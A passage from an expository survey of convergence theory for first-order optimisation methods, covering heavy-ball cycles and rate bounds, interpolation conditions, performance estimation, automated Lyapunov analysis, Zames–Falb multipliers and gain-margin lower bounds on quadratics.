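The left side reaches its maximum of 1/4 at a = L/2, and a suitable K brings a close to that value. Cycles therefore appear once C₁ reaches about 8. A tuning that keeps C₁ below this threshold has a rate of about 1 − 8/κ at best, which improves on gradient descent by a constant factor but still depends on κ rather than √κ.

The theorem of Goujaud and colleagues holds for every κ and every tuning, without these approximations, but with a weaker constant. Each tuning either cycles on some function in S(m, L) or has a rate on quadratics no better than

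(1 − C/κ)/(1 + C/κ), for any C above 50/3.

For large κ, this limit is about 1 − 33/κ. In the proof, once κ exceeds about 27, the intervals for different K overlap and, for a given β, cover every step size from some minimum up to the stability limit for quadratics. A tuning without cycles must then satisfy αL < C(1−β), and no such tuning has a better rate on quadratics than the limit.

Hernanz (2026), in *The Optimal Rate Constant of Heavy-Ball Momentum on Smooth Strongly Convex Functions*, showed that the constant is exactly 8 for large κ. The proof uses spirals that shrink by a factor of 1 − 8/κ per step, because closed cycles are not enough when β is so close to 1 that the rate estimate above fails. If a tuning converges faster than this on quadratics, some function of two variables makes the iterates follow such a spiral, so they converge no faster than 1 − 8/κ.

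Hernanz gives an explicit tuning for κ ≥ 400 that converges on the whole class at a rate of 1 − (8 − 64/√κ)/κ. The proof uses only the weighted off-by-one constraint and an energy function close to the kinetic plus potential energy of a rolling ball. At κ = 10,000, this tuning has β = 0.9586, almost the same as the optimal value for quadratics, but its step size is only about one thirteenth as large as the optimal one for quadratics.

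| Method at κ = 10,000 | Functions | Steps per decimal digit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, optimal step | S(m, L) | 11,513 |
| Heavy-ball, Hernanz's tuning | S(m, L) | 3,127 |
| Heavy-ball, lower limit for every tuning | S(m, L) | 2,877 |
| Nesterov, standard tuning | S(m, L) | about 340 |
| Heavy-ball, optimal quadratic tuning | quadratics only | 115 |

Heavy-ball is at most about four times faster than gradient descent when the guarantee has to cover the whole class. The gain is smaller at κ = 100, where a certified tuning reaches a rate of 1 − 5.03/κ and Hernanz's numerical spirals suggest that no tuning can do better than about 1 − 5.37/κ.

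The results above assume constant parameters. *A Lower Bound for the Heavy-Ball Method on Smooth Convex Functions* (2026) considers step sizes and momenta that vary on a schedule fixed in advance, for convex functions that need not be strongly convex. On this class, Nesterov's method guarantees an error in the function value proportional to 1/T² after T steps. No heavy-ball schedule with nonnegative step sizes and momenta from 0 up to 1 gives such a guarantee for the last iterate.

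### Functions of one variable

The polygon cycles require at least two dimensions, so they did not settle whether heavy-ball accelerates on functions of one variable. Goujaud, Taylor and Dieuleveut (2025) posed this question in *Open Problem* as the first of two about the method, and noted that published results on heavy-ball beyond quadratics contradict each other. Fotopoulos, Helcig and colleagues (2026) proved in *Non-Acceleration of the Heavy-Ball Method in 1D* that heavy-ball does not accelerate in one dimension either.

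The one-dimensional construction rotates the polygon by an angle φ and keeps only the horizontal coordinate of each corner, yₜ = cos(θt + φ). The heavy-ball update is linear in the points and the gradients, so the projected points also satisfy it, with the projected gradients. A single function of one variable with these gradients exists if, after sorting the points, the slope of the gradient between each pair of neighbours lies between m and L.

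Whether a suitable φ exists depends on the angle between the vectors u − my and Ly − u on the original circle. The sector constraint allows an angle of up to 90°, but a polygon cycle requires it to be at most 180°/K. This requirement is equivalent to the inequality of Goujaud and colleagues. Fotopoulos and colleagues show that, for small rotations, the lines joining neighbouring points before projection have only two directions, whatever K is. The slope conditions therefore reduce to two inequalities for φ, which can both hold if and only if the angle is at most 180°/K.

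At κ = 25 with K = 3, the angle is 51.4° and the limit is 60°, so φ can be anywhere from −46.8° to −38.2°. At the upper end of this range, multiplying the projected points by 16/7 and adding 8/25 gives 2592/1225, 792/1225 and −2208/1225, which are the points of the cycle in Lessard and colleagues' counterexample. That cycle is therefore a scaled and shifted projection of an equilateral triangle.

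Every tuning that has a polygon cycle therefore also cycles on some function of one variable, and the same bound, with C above 50/3, applies in one variable. Fotopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that Aymeric Dieuleveut and collaborators independently solved the one-variable problem at the same time.

The work came out of a student seminar at ETH Zürich on the use of AI in mathematical research. The students devised the rotation and projection themselves, and AI helped with the first version of the proof, which they then refined. AI wrote all the Lean code, which checks the main arguments, including the one-variable construction. The students checked that the Lean statements match those in the paper. The final step from cycles to a bound on the rate is not in the Lean proof. It relies on the earlier theorem of Goujaud and colleagues.

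### The conjectures of Aizerman and Kalman

In 1949 Mark Aizerman conjectured that if a feedback loop is stable for every constant slope in a range, it is also stable for every nonlinearity whose graph stays in the corresponding sector. Kalman's 1957 conjecture adds the assumption that the nonlinearity's slope stays in that range at every point, so a counterexample to it also refutes Aizerman's.

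The cycle at κ = 25 is such a counterexample in discrete time. Heavy-ball with α = 1/9 and β = 4/9 converges for every constant slope from 1 to 25, and the gradient in the example has slope 1 or 25 everywhere except at the two corners. If the conjecture were true, every tuning that converges on quadratics would also converge on every function of one variable in S(m, L).

Seiler and Carrasco had already given a general way to build periodic counterexamples for loops of this kind. They also start from a sinusoid with an adjustable phase and reduce the problem to conditions on slopes. Their phase condition means the same as the angle condition of Fotopoulos and colleagues, who learned of the connection from Andrey Kharitenko and know of no earlier work that applied the construction to heavy-ball.

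For heavy-ball with α = 0.1, β = 0.81 and m = 0.1, the previous section left a gap between κ = 131, where a search found a multiplier, and κ = 138, where a cycle was known. The polygon inequality with K = 7 holds from κ ≈ 131.3, so the method already fails there, and the gap shrinks to between 131 and about 131.3.

### Between the cycling regions

The second question concerns tunings for which numerical searches had found neither a proof of convergence nor a cycle. On a map with α and β as axes, these tunings form small gaps between the regions for consecutive values of K. Fotopoulos and colleagues found two kinds of cycle that the polygon cycles do not account for, although numerical results had suggested that the polygon cycles accounted for all of them.

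In the first kind, the iterates skip corners. With κ = 1.25, αL = 3.6 and β = 0.85, they can visit every second corner of a pentagon, tracing a five-pointed star, although they cannot cycle through the corners of any polygon in order. The second kind needs four dimensions. At κ ≈ 18.8, αL ≈ 2.63 and β ≈ 0.488, the conditions for a triangle and a square fail by a narrow margin, and no other polygon or star gives a cycle. But the iterates can rotate in two perpendicular planes at once, by 72° per step in one and 108° in the other, and return to the start after ten steps.

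Neither rotation is possible alone, because each violates some of the inequalities that the gradients of a convex function must satisfy. The combined motion only has to satisfy weighted averages of these inequalities, and all nine averages have the right sign when 27% of the squared radius is in the first plane and 73% in the second. AI found this example, and Lean checked the nine inequalities and that there is no polygon or star. Chung-En Tsai, the seminar's teaching assistant, independently found a similar example.

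Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and Takáč then settled the question by showing that each gap contains both tunings that converge on the whole class and tunings that do not. At κ = 100, heavy-ball converges with αL = 2.22 and β = 0.62. Changing these to about 2.216 and 0.623 allows a thirteen-step cycle that combines two rotations.

They also give an exact criterion for convergence. If a tuning converges with a common rate on functions of any number of variables, then some Zames–Falb multiplier with finitely many terms proves it. If no such multiplier exists, a combination of rotations yields trajectories that do not converge. So if an exact search over all such multipliers finds none that proves convergence, the method fails for that tuning. Lean proofs accompany these results.

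The criterion treats all dimensions together, and its counterexamples may need several variables, so it does not determine the exact convergence region for functions of one variable. Kharitenko showed that the multiplier test is too conservative for some scalar loops. Fotopoulos and colleagues conjecture that, in two dimensions, any tuning that has a cycle also has a polygon or star cycle.

The best rate in one variable is also unknown. For large κ it has the form 1 − c/κ, and Hernanz shows that c is at least 8 and at most 50/3. The closed cycles used in earlier proofs cannot lower the upper bound below 16. It is unknown whether the constant 8 still holds in higher dimensions for smoother functions. Hernanz's spirals require a function that is not twice differentiable at its minimiser, because otherwise the iterates would eventually converge at the faster rate for quadratics.

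## How close are the certified rates to the true worst case?

For Nesterov's method with its standard tuning at κ = 100, the off-by-one constraint certifies a rate of 0.928, while the slowest quadratic gives 0.900. The true worst case over S(m, L) lies between 0.900 and 0.928. If it is below 0.928, the constraints may admit signals that no convex function produces, or the constraints may be good enough but a quadratic energy in a few variables may be too simple to prove the rate they imply. Turner gives the first explanation for the weakness of the circle and Popov criteria, since many nonlinearities fit in the same sector.

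### Which data can come from a convex function?

An algorithm learns about f only at the points it visits. Suppose we have a list of points xᵢ with gradients gᵢ and function values fᵢ. Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur (2015), in *Smooth Strongly Convex Interpolation and Exact Worst-case Performance of First-order Methods*, prove that some function in S(m, L) has exactly these gradients and values if and only if

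fᵢ ≥ fⱼ + gⱼᵀ(xᵢ − xⱼ) + [‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² − 2m(gᵢ − gⱼ)ᵀ(xᵢ − xⱼ) + mL‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²] / (2(L − m))

for every ordered pair i, j. These are the interpolation conditions. Each one is the co-coercivity inequality from the section on constraints, with the subtracted parabola put back. Every function in the class was already known to satisfy it. The new part is the converse, that a finite list satisfying it always comes from some function.

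The proof reduces the problem to convex functions without curvature bounds. Subtracting a parabola of curvature m removes the lower bound and leaves an upper bound of L − m. The Legendre–Fenchel conjugate, which exchanges points and gradients, turns this into a lower bound of 1/(L − m), and a second subtraction removes it. For the resulting functions, the condition is fᵢ ≥ fⱼ + gⱼᵀ(xᵢ − xⱼ), and the maximum of the tangent planes fits the list.

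Other textbook descriptions of the class fail this test. With m = 0 and L = 1, the members are the functions that lie on or above their tangents and whose gradients change by at most the distance moved. A value of 1 and slope of −2 at x = −1, together with a value of 0 and slope of −1 at x = 0, satisfy both properties between these two points. But the tangent at 0 passes through (−1, 1), so a function with slope −2 there would drop below that tangent immediately to the right. The data violate the interpolation condition, which requires a value of at least 1.5 at x = −1.

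The constraints of Lessard and colleagues contain no function values. Adding the interpolation conditions around a closed cycle of points also eliminates these values, because each fᵢ cancels. Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur note that the inequalities from all possible cycles are still necessary and sufficient for interpolation. The sector constraint comes from the cycle that runs from the minimiser to one iterate and back, and the off-by-one constraint, summed up to step k, comes from the cycle that runs from the minimiser through y₀, y₁, …, yₖ and back. A proof that uses only these two constraints therefore ignores most of the cycles.

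### The worst case as an optimisation problem

Drori and Teboulle (2012), in *Performance of first-order methods for smooth convex minimization*, observed that finding an algorithm's worst case is an optimisation problem, which they called performance estimation. The problem is to maximise f(x_N) − f(x⋆) over all functions in the class and all starting points within distance R of the minimiser. The unknown is a function, but the result depends only on its gradients and values at x₀, …, x_N and x⋆, so a finite list of these can replace the function.

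Put the minimiser at the origin, with value 0. If the step sizes are fixed in advance, every xᵢ is a known combination of x₀ and the gradients. Let G be the matrix of all inner products among x₀, g₀, …, g_N, which has N + 2 rows. The problem becomes

maximise f_N subject to the interpolation conditions for all pairs, ‖x₀‖² ≤ R² and G ⪰ 0.

All of this is linear in the entries of G and the function values, so the problem is a semidefinite program. A solution G factors into vectors, and by the interpolation theorem, some function fits them. The optimal value is therefore the exact worst case after N steps if f is allowed to have at least N + 2 variables. In fewer dimensions the value is still an upper bound, but an exact answer requires limiting the rank of G, which makes the problem nonconvex.

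The case of one gradient step works out by hand. Take m = 0, L = 1 and a step size of 3/2, so x₁ = x₀ − (3/2)g₀. The solver's multipliers are ½, ½ and ½, and they give the identity

f₁ = ½a + ½b + ½c + ⅛‖x₀‖² − ½‖½x₀ − g₀ − g₁‖²,

where

a = f₁ − f₀ + g₁ᵀ(x₀ − x₁) + ½‖g₀ − g₁‖²,

b = f₀ − g₀ᵀx₀ + ½‖g₀‖²,

c = f₁ − g₁ᵀx₁ + ½‖g₁‖².

Under the interpolation conditions, a, b and c are at most zero, so f₁ ≤ R²/8. The parabola f(x) = ½x² attains this bound, because a step from R lands at −R/2.

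For N steps of gradient descent of size h/L, with h between 0 and 1, Drori and Teboulle proved the bound LR²/(4Nh + 2), which at h = 1 is about half the textbook value of LR²/(2N). The bound is exact, and the worst function is a parabola near the minimum and a straight line further out, where the iterates stay on the straight part. For longer steps, they conjectured that the worst function is either this one or the parabola ½Lx², on which the iterates overshoot. *A Proof of Exact Convergence Rate of Gradient Descent. Part I* (2024) measures progress differently, as the squared gradient norm after N steps divided by the initial gap between the function value and its minimum.

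To keep the problem manageable, Drori and Teboulle had used only 2N + 1 of the (N + 1)(N + 2) available conditions: those between successive iterates and those that compare the minimiser with each iterate. Dropping the rest does not loosen the bound for steps up to 1/L. Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur found that it does for longer steps, by solving the full program at the step size that is optimal for each N under the conjecture.

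| Steps N | Step size × L | Bound from the reduced set of conditions | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5000 | LR²/8.00 | LR²/8.00 |
| 10 | 1.8341 | LR²/59.80 | LR²/75.36 |
| 100 | 1.9705 | LR²/451.72 | LR²/790.22 |

At N = 100, the missing conditions make the bound 1.75 times too large. The full program for this case has 10,302 inequalities and a matrix with 102 rows, but the IQC program for a momentum method has a 5 × 5 matrix however many steps the algorithm takes.

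What the small program gives up is accuracy over a finite number of steps. Consider gradient descent with α = 1/L and κ = 100. The IQC bound on the distance, 0.99ᴺR, is exact for every N, because a parabola attains it. But turning it into a bound on the function value, through f ≤ (L/2)‖x‖², gives 0.818 × LR²/2 after ten steps, when the true worst case is 0.043 × LR²/2. The second number comes from a formula that Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur inferred from their numerical solutions. At this step size it is

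(LR²/2) / (1 + κ((1 − 1/κ)⁻²ᴺ − 1)),

and for κ = 100 their general version matched the semidefinite program to within one part in a billion for every N they compared, up to 30. Both bounds eventually shrink at the same rate, but the ratio between them grows towards κ. Textbook bounds are not always this loose. For Nesterov's method on smooth convex functions, the usual one is only about 15% too high after 30 steps.

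### Letting the computer choose the energy

*Lyapunov Functions for First-Order Methods* (Taylor, Van Scoy and Lessard, 2018) combines the exact conditions of performance estimation with the fixed size of the IQC program. Its energy V is a quadratic form in the most recent iterates and gradients plus a weighted sum of the most recent function values. For a momentum method, V uses two iterates, two gradients and two function values, so the unknowns are a 4 × 4 matrix and two weights.

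V must be positive away from the minimiser, and Vₖ₊₁ ≤ ρ²Vₖ must hold at every step. Both conditions need to hold only for data that a function in S(m, L) can produce, so the proof of each may add interpolation conditions with nonnegative multipliers. For a momentum method, this gives a 4 × 4 LMI with 6 multipliers for positivity and a 5 × 5 LMI with 12 multipliers for the decrease. If V were fixed, finding the best ρ² would be a one-step performance estimation problem that maximises Vₖ₊₁/Vₖ. Here the program must also find V, but it needs only one step, so its size does not grow with N.

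The search is tight in the sense that the program has a solution if and only if some energy of this form proves rate ρ for every function in S(m, L) in every dimension. So if the solver correctly finds no solution, no such energy exists. The algorithm may still converge at rate ρ, and an energy that uses three iterates, or one that is not quadratic, might prove it. The result also doesn't rule out an energy that works only for functions of one variable, since the argument needs at least as many dimensions as there are independent vectors, which is five for the decrease condition of a momentum method.

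For gradient descent, heavy-ball and Nesterov's method, the computed rates match those from IQCs. The IQC calculation is the same program with the extra requirement that all function values cancel, so this requirement does not worsen the rates for these three methods. The rates did get worse when the matrix had to be positive definite and the weights had to be positive, a restriction that makes V positive without using the interpolation conditions.

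For Nesterov's method with the standard tuning, one can also compare the certificate with the true worst case when κ is large. In the frequency test, p_m(z) = (z − r)² with r = 1 − 1/√κ, and p_L(z) = z². Write ρ = 1 − c/√κ and z = ρe^{iω} with ω = w/√κ. To leading order, the off-by-one multiplier 1 − ρ²z⁻¹ is (c + iw)/√κ, p_m is (1 − c + iw)²/κ, and p_L is 1. The real part of the product is then proportional to

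c(1 − c)² + (2 − 3c)w²,

which is nonnegative for every w exactly when c ≤ 2/3. The certified rate therefore behaves like 1 − 2/(3√κ), and this is the true worst-case rate that Pokutta and Stellato report. For hard problems the certificate has no slack in the leading term. The remaining gap to the rate on quadratics is real, because other functions in the class are slower.

Later work extends the search to more problems. Upadhyaya, Banert and colleagues (2023), in *Automated tight Lyapunov analysis for first-order methods*, give a necessary and sufficient test for sums of several convex functions, some of which may have kinks. They apply it to the Chambolle–Pock method, which minimises a sum of two convex functions, one applied after a linear map. When that map is the identity, their test proves convergence for a much larger range of parameters than before. The AutoLyap software of 2025 automates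 analyses of this kind. Miller and colleagues analyse such sums with IQCs and note that adding points to the interpolation problem makes the performance estimation approach less conservative.

### What a failed test proves

For heavy-ball at κ = 9, the optimal tuning for quadratics with m = 1 and L = 9 is α = β = 1/4. The sector constraint cannot certify convergence here, since its limit is 5.83. To see what stands in the way, let the iterates move round the unit circle in quarter turns, from (0, −1) to (1, 0) to (0, 1) and so on. The update produces this motion if the gradient at (1, 0) is (5, −3) and the gradients at the other points are rotated copies. The sector expression at (1, 0) is

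(4, −3)ᵀ(4, 3) = 16 − 9 = 7,

and it has the same value at every other step. So the trajectory obeys the sector constraint forever and never converges.

No function in S(1, 9) has these gradients, because they violate the off-by-one constraint. Each term of the constraint after the first is −17, so the running total is 7, then −10, then −27. The off-by-one certificate proves that heavy-ball converges on the whole class at κ = 9.

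Van Scoy and Lessard (2019), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints*, consider a linear system with any finite set of IQCs and take the infimum of the values of ρ for which the LMI has a solution. If the infimum is below 1, every trajectory that obeys the constraints converges. If it equals 1, then under a technical condition they construct a trajectory that obeys the constraints and does not converge. Semidefinite duality gives a matrix of inner products between states and inputs that one step of the system leaves unchanged. Factoring this matrix gives a starting state and a rotation, and applying the rotation repeatedly generates the trajectory.

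The trajectory satisfies the constraints in a weak sense, meaning that the running totals stay above some fixed number, which may be negative. If there is only one constraint, starting the trajectory later raises this bound to zero.

The technical condition holds whenever the eigenvalues of the rotation are all different, but checking it in general is NP-hard. Van Scoy and Lessard left open whether constructing a bad trajectory requires the condition. Their theorem also does not establish whether a convex function could produce the trajectory. In the heavy-ball example, no convex function can.

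### Are Zames–Falb multipliers enough?

When no Zames–Falb multiplier can certify convergence, the reason is sometimes that the method fails to converge on an actual function. At a frequency of 360°/K per step, every z⁻ʲ is a K-th root of unity. However long the multiplier is, M(z) is therefore 1 minus a weighted average of these roots and zero, and its phase is at most 90° − 180°/K. If p_L lags p_m by more than 180° − 180°/K, no multiplier can compensate for the lag. But then the vectors u − my and Ly − u are less than 180°/K apart, which is the previous section's condition for a polygon cycle. So for heavy-ball, the same frequency that rules out every multiplier also provides a function on which the method cycles. *Duality bounds for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* covers arguments that exclude all multipliers at once.

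Wang and colleagues' conjecture about loops without a suitable multiplier would extend this to every loop with a scalar nonlinearity. In *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of Discrete-Time O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers*, Su, Seiler and colleagues (2021) attribute the conjecture to Joaquin Carrasco. They state it for a stable linear system in feedback with a memoryless scalar nonlinearity that never decreases and whose output is at most some constant times its input in size. Under the conjecture, the loop is stable for all such nonlinearities, with a common bound on how much it amplifies disturbances, only if a suitable Zames–Falb multiplier exists. It has been known since Willems and Brockett that such a multiplier is sufficient.

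Their analysis starts from the order of the signals. If w is the output for the input v, a larger input never has a smaller output. By the rearrangement inequality, this is equivalent to

Σ vₜwₜ ≥ Σ v_π(t) wₜ for every permutation π of the time steps.

Zames–Falb constraints use only the permutations that shift all steps by the same amount. General permutations correspond to multipliers that change over time. Su and colleagues prove that if the linear system is time-invariant and one of these multipliers works, then a time-invariant multiplier works too.

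The harder direction is to show that when no multiplier works, some nonlinearity makes the loop unstable. The tool for this is the S-procedure. If no weighted sum of the constraints proves stability, it gives a single signal that satisfies every constraint but violates the stability condition. The available version handles only finitely many constraints, and there are infinitely many permutations. Su and colleagues therefore restrict π to patterns that repeat after T steps and move each index by at most B. They can then prove that a multiplier is necessary, but only for a larger set of signals, some of which no monotone function can produce. As T and B grow, this set shrinks to the signals that monotone functions can produce, but the number of constraints grows without limit and the proof fails. The conjecture was still open in 2021.

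The answer depends on the number of variables. Kharitenko's result on scalar loops means that multipliers are not always necessary in one variable, but Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and Takáč proved that they are necessary for heavy-ball on functions of any number of variables. The performance estimation program is likewise exact only if the function is allowed to have enough variables.

A short multiplier is often enough. For heavy-ball with α = 0.1, β = 0.81 and m = 0.1, the off-by-one multiplier alone proves convergence for κ up to about 131.0. The seven-step polygon cycle appears at about κ = 131.3, so longer multipliers could extend the guarantee by at most about 0.3.

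## How fast can any fixed linear algorithm be on quadratic functions?

On quadratic functions, heavy-ball with its optimal tuning converges at the rate r = (√κ−1)/(√κ+1), faster than gradient descent or Nesterov's method with their best tunings. Heavy-ball stores only one previous point, but no algorithm with fixed matrices has a better worst-case rate than r on quadratics with slopes between m and L, even if it stores more points or combines several old gradients.

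### A gain-margin problem

Control engineers often know a system only up to a constant factor, called its gain. The gain margin of a controller is the ratio of the largest to the smallest gain at which the loop stays stable. In the early 1980s Allen Tannenbaum worked out the largest gain margin that a linear controller can achieve for a given system.

Choosing an algorithm for quadratics is the same problem. Along each eigenvector, the gradient is the error times a slope λ between m and L. So λ is the unknown gain, and κ is the required gain margin. For a rate of ρ, all poles of the loop must stay within radius ρ for every λ in this range.

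Let G be the transfer function from gradient to output. The loop with slope λ has a pole wherever 1 − λG(z) = 0, which puts three conditions on G:

- G(z) is never a real number from 1/L to 1/m when |z| > ρ, because G(z) = 1/λ would mean a pole outside the permitted radius.
- G(1) = ∞, because the loop must be able to rest at any minimiser, and nowhere else.
- G(∞) = 0, because the algorithm cannot use a gradient that it has not yet computed.

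(A factor that cancels in G is a pole of the loop for every λ, so it already lies within radius ρ and does not affect these conditions.)

Outside the circle |z| = ρ, then, G must go from 0 at z = ∞ to ∞ at z = 1 without taking any value in a slit on the real line. An analytic function with a restricted range can change quickly only near the boundary of its domain. The point z = 1 therefore cannot be too far from the circle, so ρ cannot be too small.

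### The proof

First, a Möbius map straightens out the slit. Let

W = (1 − LG)/(1 − mG).

On the slit, G = 1/λ, so W = −(L − λ)/(λ − m), which runs from 0 to −∞ as λ falls from L to m. So W is never zero, negative or infinite for |z| > ρ. The other two conditions become W(∞) = 1 and W(1) = κ.

Because W avoids the negative real axis, it has an analytic square root S with positive real part. It satisfies S(∞) = 1 and S(1) = √κ.

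The last step is the Schwarz–Pick inequality. Suppose S is analytic with positive real part for |z| > ρ, including z = ∞, and takes the positive values a at ∞ and b at 1. Then

|b − a|/(b + a) ≤ ρ.

To prove this, let F = (S − a)/(S + a). S is closer to a than to −a, so |F| < 1. Since F(∞) = 0, the product zF(z) is analytic even at infinity. On a circle of radius s slightly larger than ρ, |zF(z)| < s. The modulus of an analytic function is largest on the boundary of its region, so the same bound holds everywhere outside the circle. Letting s shrink to ρ gives |zF(z)| ≤ ρ, and setting z = 1 gives the inequality.

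With a = 1 and b = √κ, the result is

ρ ≥ (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) = r.

### Heavy-ball is the only solution

If ρ = r, the function zF(z) reaches its largest possible size at z = 1, inside the region, and an analytic function can do that only if it is constant. So F(z) = r/z, which gives S = (z + r)/(z − r) and

W = (z + r)²/(z − r)².

W is also the ratio p_L/p_m of the polynomials in the frequency test, and these are heavy-ball's two perfect squares. Solving for G gives

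G(z) = −4rz / ((L − m)(z − 1)(z − r²)),

which is heavy-ball with α = 4r/(L − m) = 4/(√L + √m)² and β = r². An algorithm with a longer memory can attain the bound only if its extra poles and zeros cancel and leave this function.

Wu and colleagues derive the same result from Tannenbaum's theorem. They use the closed-loop response T = −gG/(1 − gG), where g = √(mL) is a typical slope. T is a Möbius transform of G, so the slit becomes two rays that meet at infinity, and the conditions at z = ∞ and z = 1 become T = 0 and T = 1. A Möbius transform, a square root and another Möbius transform then map the permitted values of T into the unit disc. For a system with one unstable pole p and a zero at infinity, the theorem limits the gain margin to ((|p|+1)/(|p|−1))². Rescaling z by ρ puts the pole at 1/ρ, so for ρ = 9/11 the limit is exactly 100, or 40 decibels.

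Yurii Nesterov had already found the same number using a quadratic in infinitely many variables, on which no first-order method can reduce the error by more than a factor of r per step. Ugrinovskii, Petersen and Shames (2023), in *A Robust Control Approach to Asymptotic Optimality of the Heavy Ball Method*, point out that this did not settle the finite-dimensional case, because the comparable bounds in n dimensions cover only a number of steps that depends on n, whereas a convergence rate describes what happens as the number of steps grows without limit. Their gain-margin proof establishes the bound in finite dimensions for methods that use any fixed number of past points and gradients. The bound holds even in one variable because it comes from not knowing λ; if λ were known, one gradient step of size 1/λ would reach the minimum.

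Networks of agents that average their values face the same limit. Each agent repeatedly adjusts its value towards those of its neighbours, and the nonzero eigenvalues of the network's Laplacian matrix take the place of the slopes. Yi, Chai and Zhang (2021), in *Convergence Rate of Accelerated Average Consensus with Local Node Memory*, prove that remembering one earlier value gives the best worst-case rate when only the range of these eigenvalues is known. More memory can help on a known network. They find that remembering three earlier values speeds up convergence on a star, where every other agent communicates only with a central one. An unweighted star with N agents has just two distinct nonzero eigenvalues, 1 and N, so an algorithm for it does not have to handle the values between them.

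### Periodic schedules

An algorithm could also repeat a cycle of n different step sizes. In control, a controller that varies periodically in this way can remove the limit on the gain margin caused by a zero at a finite point outside the unit circle.

The zero at infinity limits how fast optimisation algorithms can converge, and a schedule cannot remove it. Wu and colleagues stack the n steps of a cycle into one vector, which makes the loop time-invariant again, with an n × n matrix as its transfer function. Each step can use only gradients from earlier steps, so at z = ∞ this matrix has nonzero entries only below the diagonal, and all its eigenvalues are therefore zero. Under this condition, the interpolation problem for a whole cycle has a solution only if ρⁿ > rⁿ, which is equivalent to the earlier bound, ρ > r.

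Gradient descent with a repeating cycle of n step sizes α₁, …, αₙ can come close to the rate r. On a parabola whose gradient has slope λ, one cycle multiplies the error by (1 − α₁λ)(1 − α₂λ)…(1 − αₙλ). With the best step sizes, this product is a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial in λ, and the rate per step is r(2/(1 + r²ⁿ))^(1/n), which approaches r from above as n grows.

| Step sizes per cycle, κ = 100 | Rate on quadratics | Steps per decimal digit |
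|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 115 |
| 2 | 0.962 | 59 |
| 10 | 0.875 | 17 |
| 100 | 0.824 | 12 |
| Heavy-ball | 0.818 | 11 |

For m = 1 and L = 100, the two-step schedule alternates between 0.0117 and 0.0645. The longer step is more than three times the stability limit for a constant step size, but the shorter step compensates.

### Implicit algorithms

The condition G(∞) = 0 disappears if xₖ₊₁ may depend on the gradient at xₖ₊₁ itself. Such an algorithm is implicit, because each step has to solve an equation for the new point. Let G(∞) = −δ with δ > 0. Then W(∞) = (1 + Lδ)/(1 + mδ), and the Schwarz–Pick inequality, with a equal to the square root of this number, gives Wu and colleagues' bound

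ρ ≥ (√(κ+Lδ) − √(1+Lδ)) / (√(κ+Lδ) + √(1+Lδ)).

As δ grows, the bound tends to zero because the start and end values of S move closer together. For each δ, some algorithm attains the bound.

For a quadratic with second-derivative matrix Q, the optimal algorithm is heavy-ball with each gradient multiplied by (I + δQ)⁻¹. This replaces every slope λ by λ/(1 + δλ). With m = 1, L = 100 and δ = 0.1, the new slopes run from 0.91 to 9.09, so the condition ratio falls from 100 to 10 and the rate improves from 0.818 to 0.519. Setting δ = 0 gives ordinary heavy-ball. As δ grows, the method approaches Newton's method, which minimises a quadratic in one step.

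Each step must now solve a linear system with the matrix I + δQ, whose condition ratio in this example is also 10. Wu and colleagues suggest the method for problems where Q is too badly conditioned to invert accurately but I + δQ is not. Using a fixed number of gradient steps to solve the system would make the inner and outer steps together an explicit periodic algorithm, which cannot beat the original bound of r per gradient evaluation.

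### What carries over to other convex functions

The lower bound r also applies to S(m, L), because this class contains the quadratics. Heavy-ball attains the bound only on quadratics. It is the only candidate for attaining r on the whole class, and it fails on S(m, L) for κ above 9 + 4√5. Therefore no fixed linear algorithm with one gradient per step attains r on the whole class for such κ.

For a guarantee on S(m, L), the circle criterion requires G to avoid the whole disc that has the slit as its diameter, not just the slit. W itself then has a positive real part, so the inequality applies without the square root, with b = κ instead of √κ. The table gives the best rates for explicit and implicit algorithms in both settings. The last column uses κ = 100 and δ = 1/√(mL) for the implicit algorithms.

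| Algorithm | Valid for | Best rate | κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Quadratics only | (√κ−1)/(√κ+1) | 0.818 |
| Implicit | Quadratics only | (√(κ+Lδ)−√(1+Lδ))/(√(κ+Lδ)+√(1+Lδ)) | 0.519 |
| Explicit, circle criterion | All of S(m, L) | (κ−1)/(κ+1) | 0.980 |
| Implicit, circle criterion | All of S(m, L) | (κ−1)/(κ+1+2Lδ) | 0.818 |

The third row is the rate of gradient descent with α = 2/(L+m). No explicit algorithm, however long its memory, can be certified to converge faster using the sector constraint alone. A proof of acceleration on S(m, L) must therefore use constraints that link different steps, as LMI-based designs do.

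In the fourth row, the equation for the new point is nonlinear. Solving it means minimising δf(ξ) + ½‖ξ − v‖² over ξ, where v is the result of an ordinary gradient step. A larger δ means fewer steps, but each is harder because the subproblem's condition ratio is (1+Lδ)/(1+mδ). Wu and colleagues leave open which δ gives the best trade-off.

### Nevanlinna–Pick interpolation

The proof of the bound used the values of a function at two points. Harder design problems prescribe values at more points, and Nevanlinna–Pick interpolation handles these. Given points z₁, …, z_N in the unit disc and target values w₁, …, w_N, it determines whether some analytic function from the disc into itself takes those values. Such a function exists exactly when the Pick matrix, with entries

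(1 − wᵢ·conj wⱼ)/(1 − zᵢ·conj zⱼ),

has no negative eigenvalue. In the quadratic problem, replacing z by ρ/z moves the region into the unit disc. The points are then 0 and ρ, the values are 0 and r, and the Pick matrix is (1, 1; 1, (1−r²)/(1−ρ²)). Its determinant is nonnegative exactly when ρ ≥ r.

A recursive procedure constructs the solutions by removing one condition at a time. A designer can therefore start from the required properties and obtain the best rate and the algorithm together, instead of proposing an algorithm and analysing it afterwards.

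Ozaslan, Georgiou and Jovanovic (2025), in *Automated algorithm design via Nevanlinna-Pick interpolation*, apply this to minimising f(x) subject to linear constraints Ex = q. At the solution, the gradient need not vanish in the directions that the constraints fix. There the transfer function must be zero at z = 1, so that a constant gradient has no lasting effect. In the remaining directions it must be infinite at z = 1, as before. The resulting algorithm has the rate

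ρ = max(1 − 2/(κ+1), (1 − 1/κ_E)^ℓ),

where κ_E is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of EᵀE, and ℓ is proportional to the number of matrix multiplications per iteration. The proof uses the circle criterion, so the rate holds for all of S(m, L), but it depends on κ instead of √κ.

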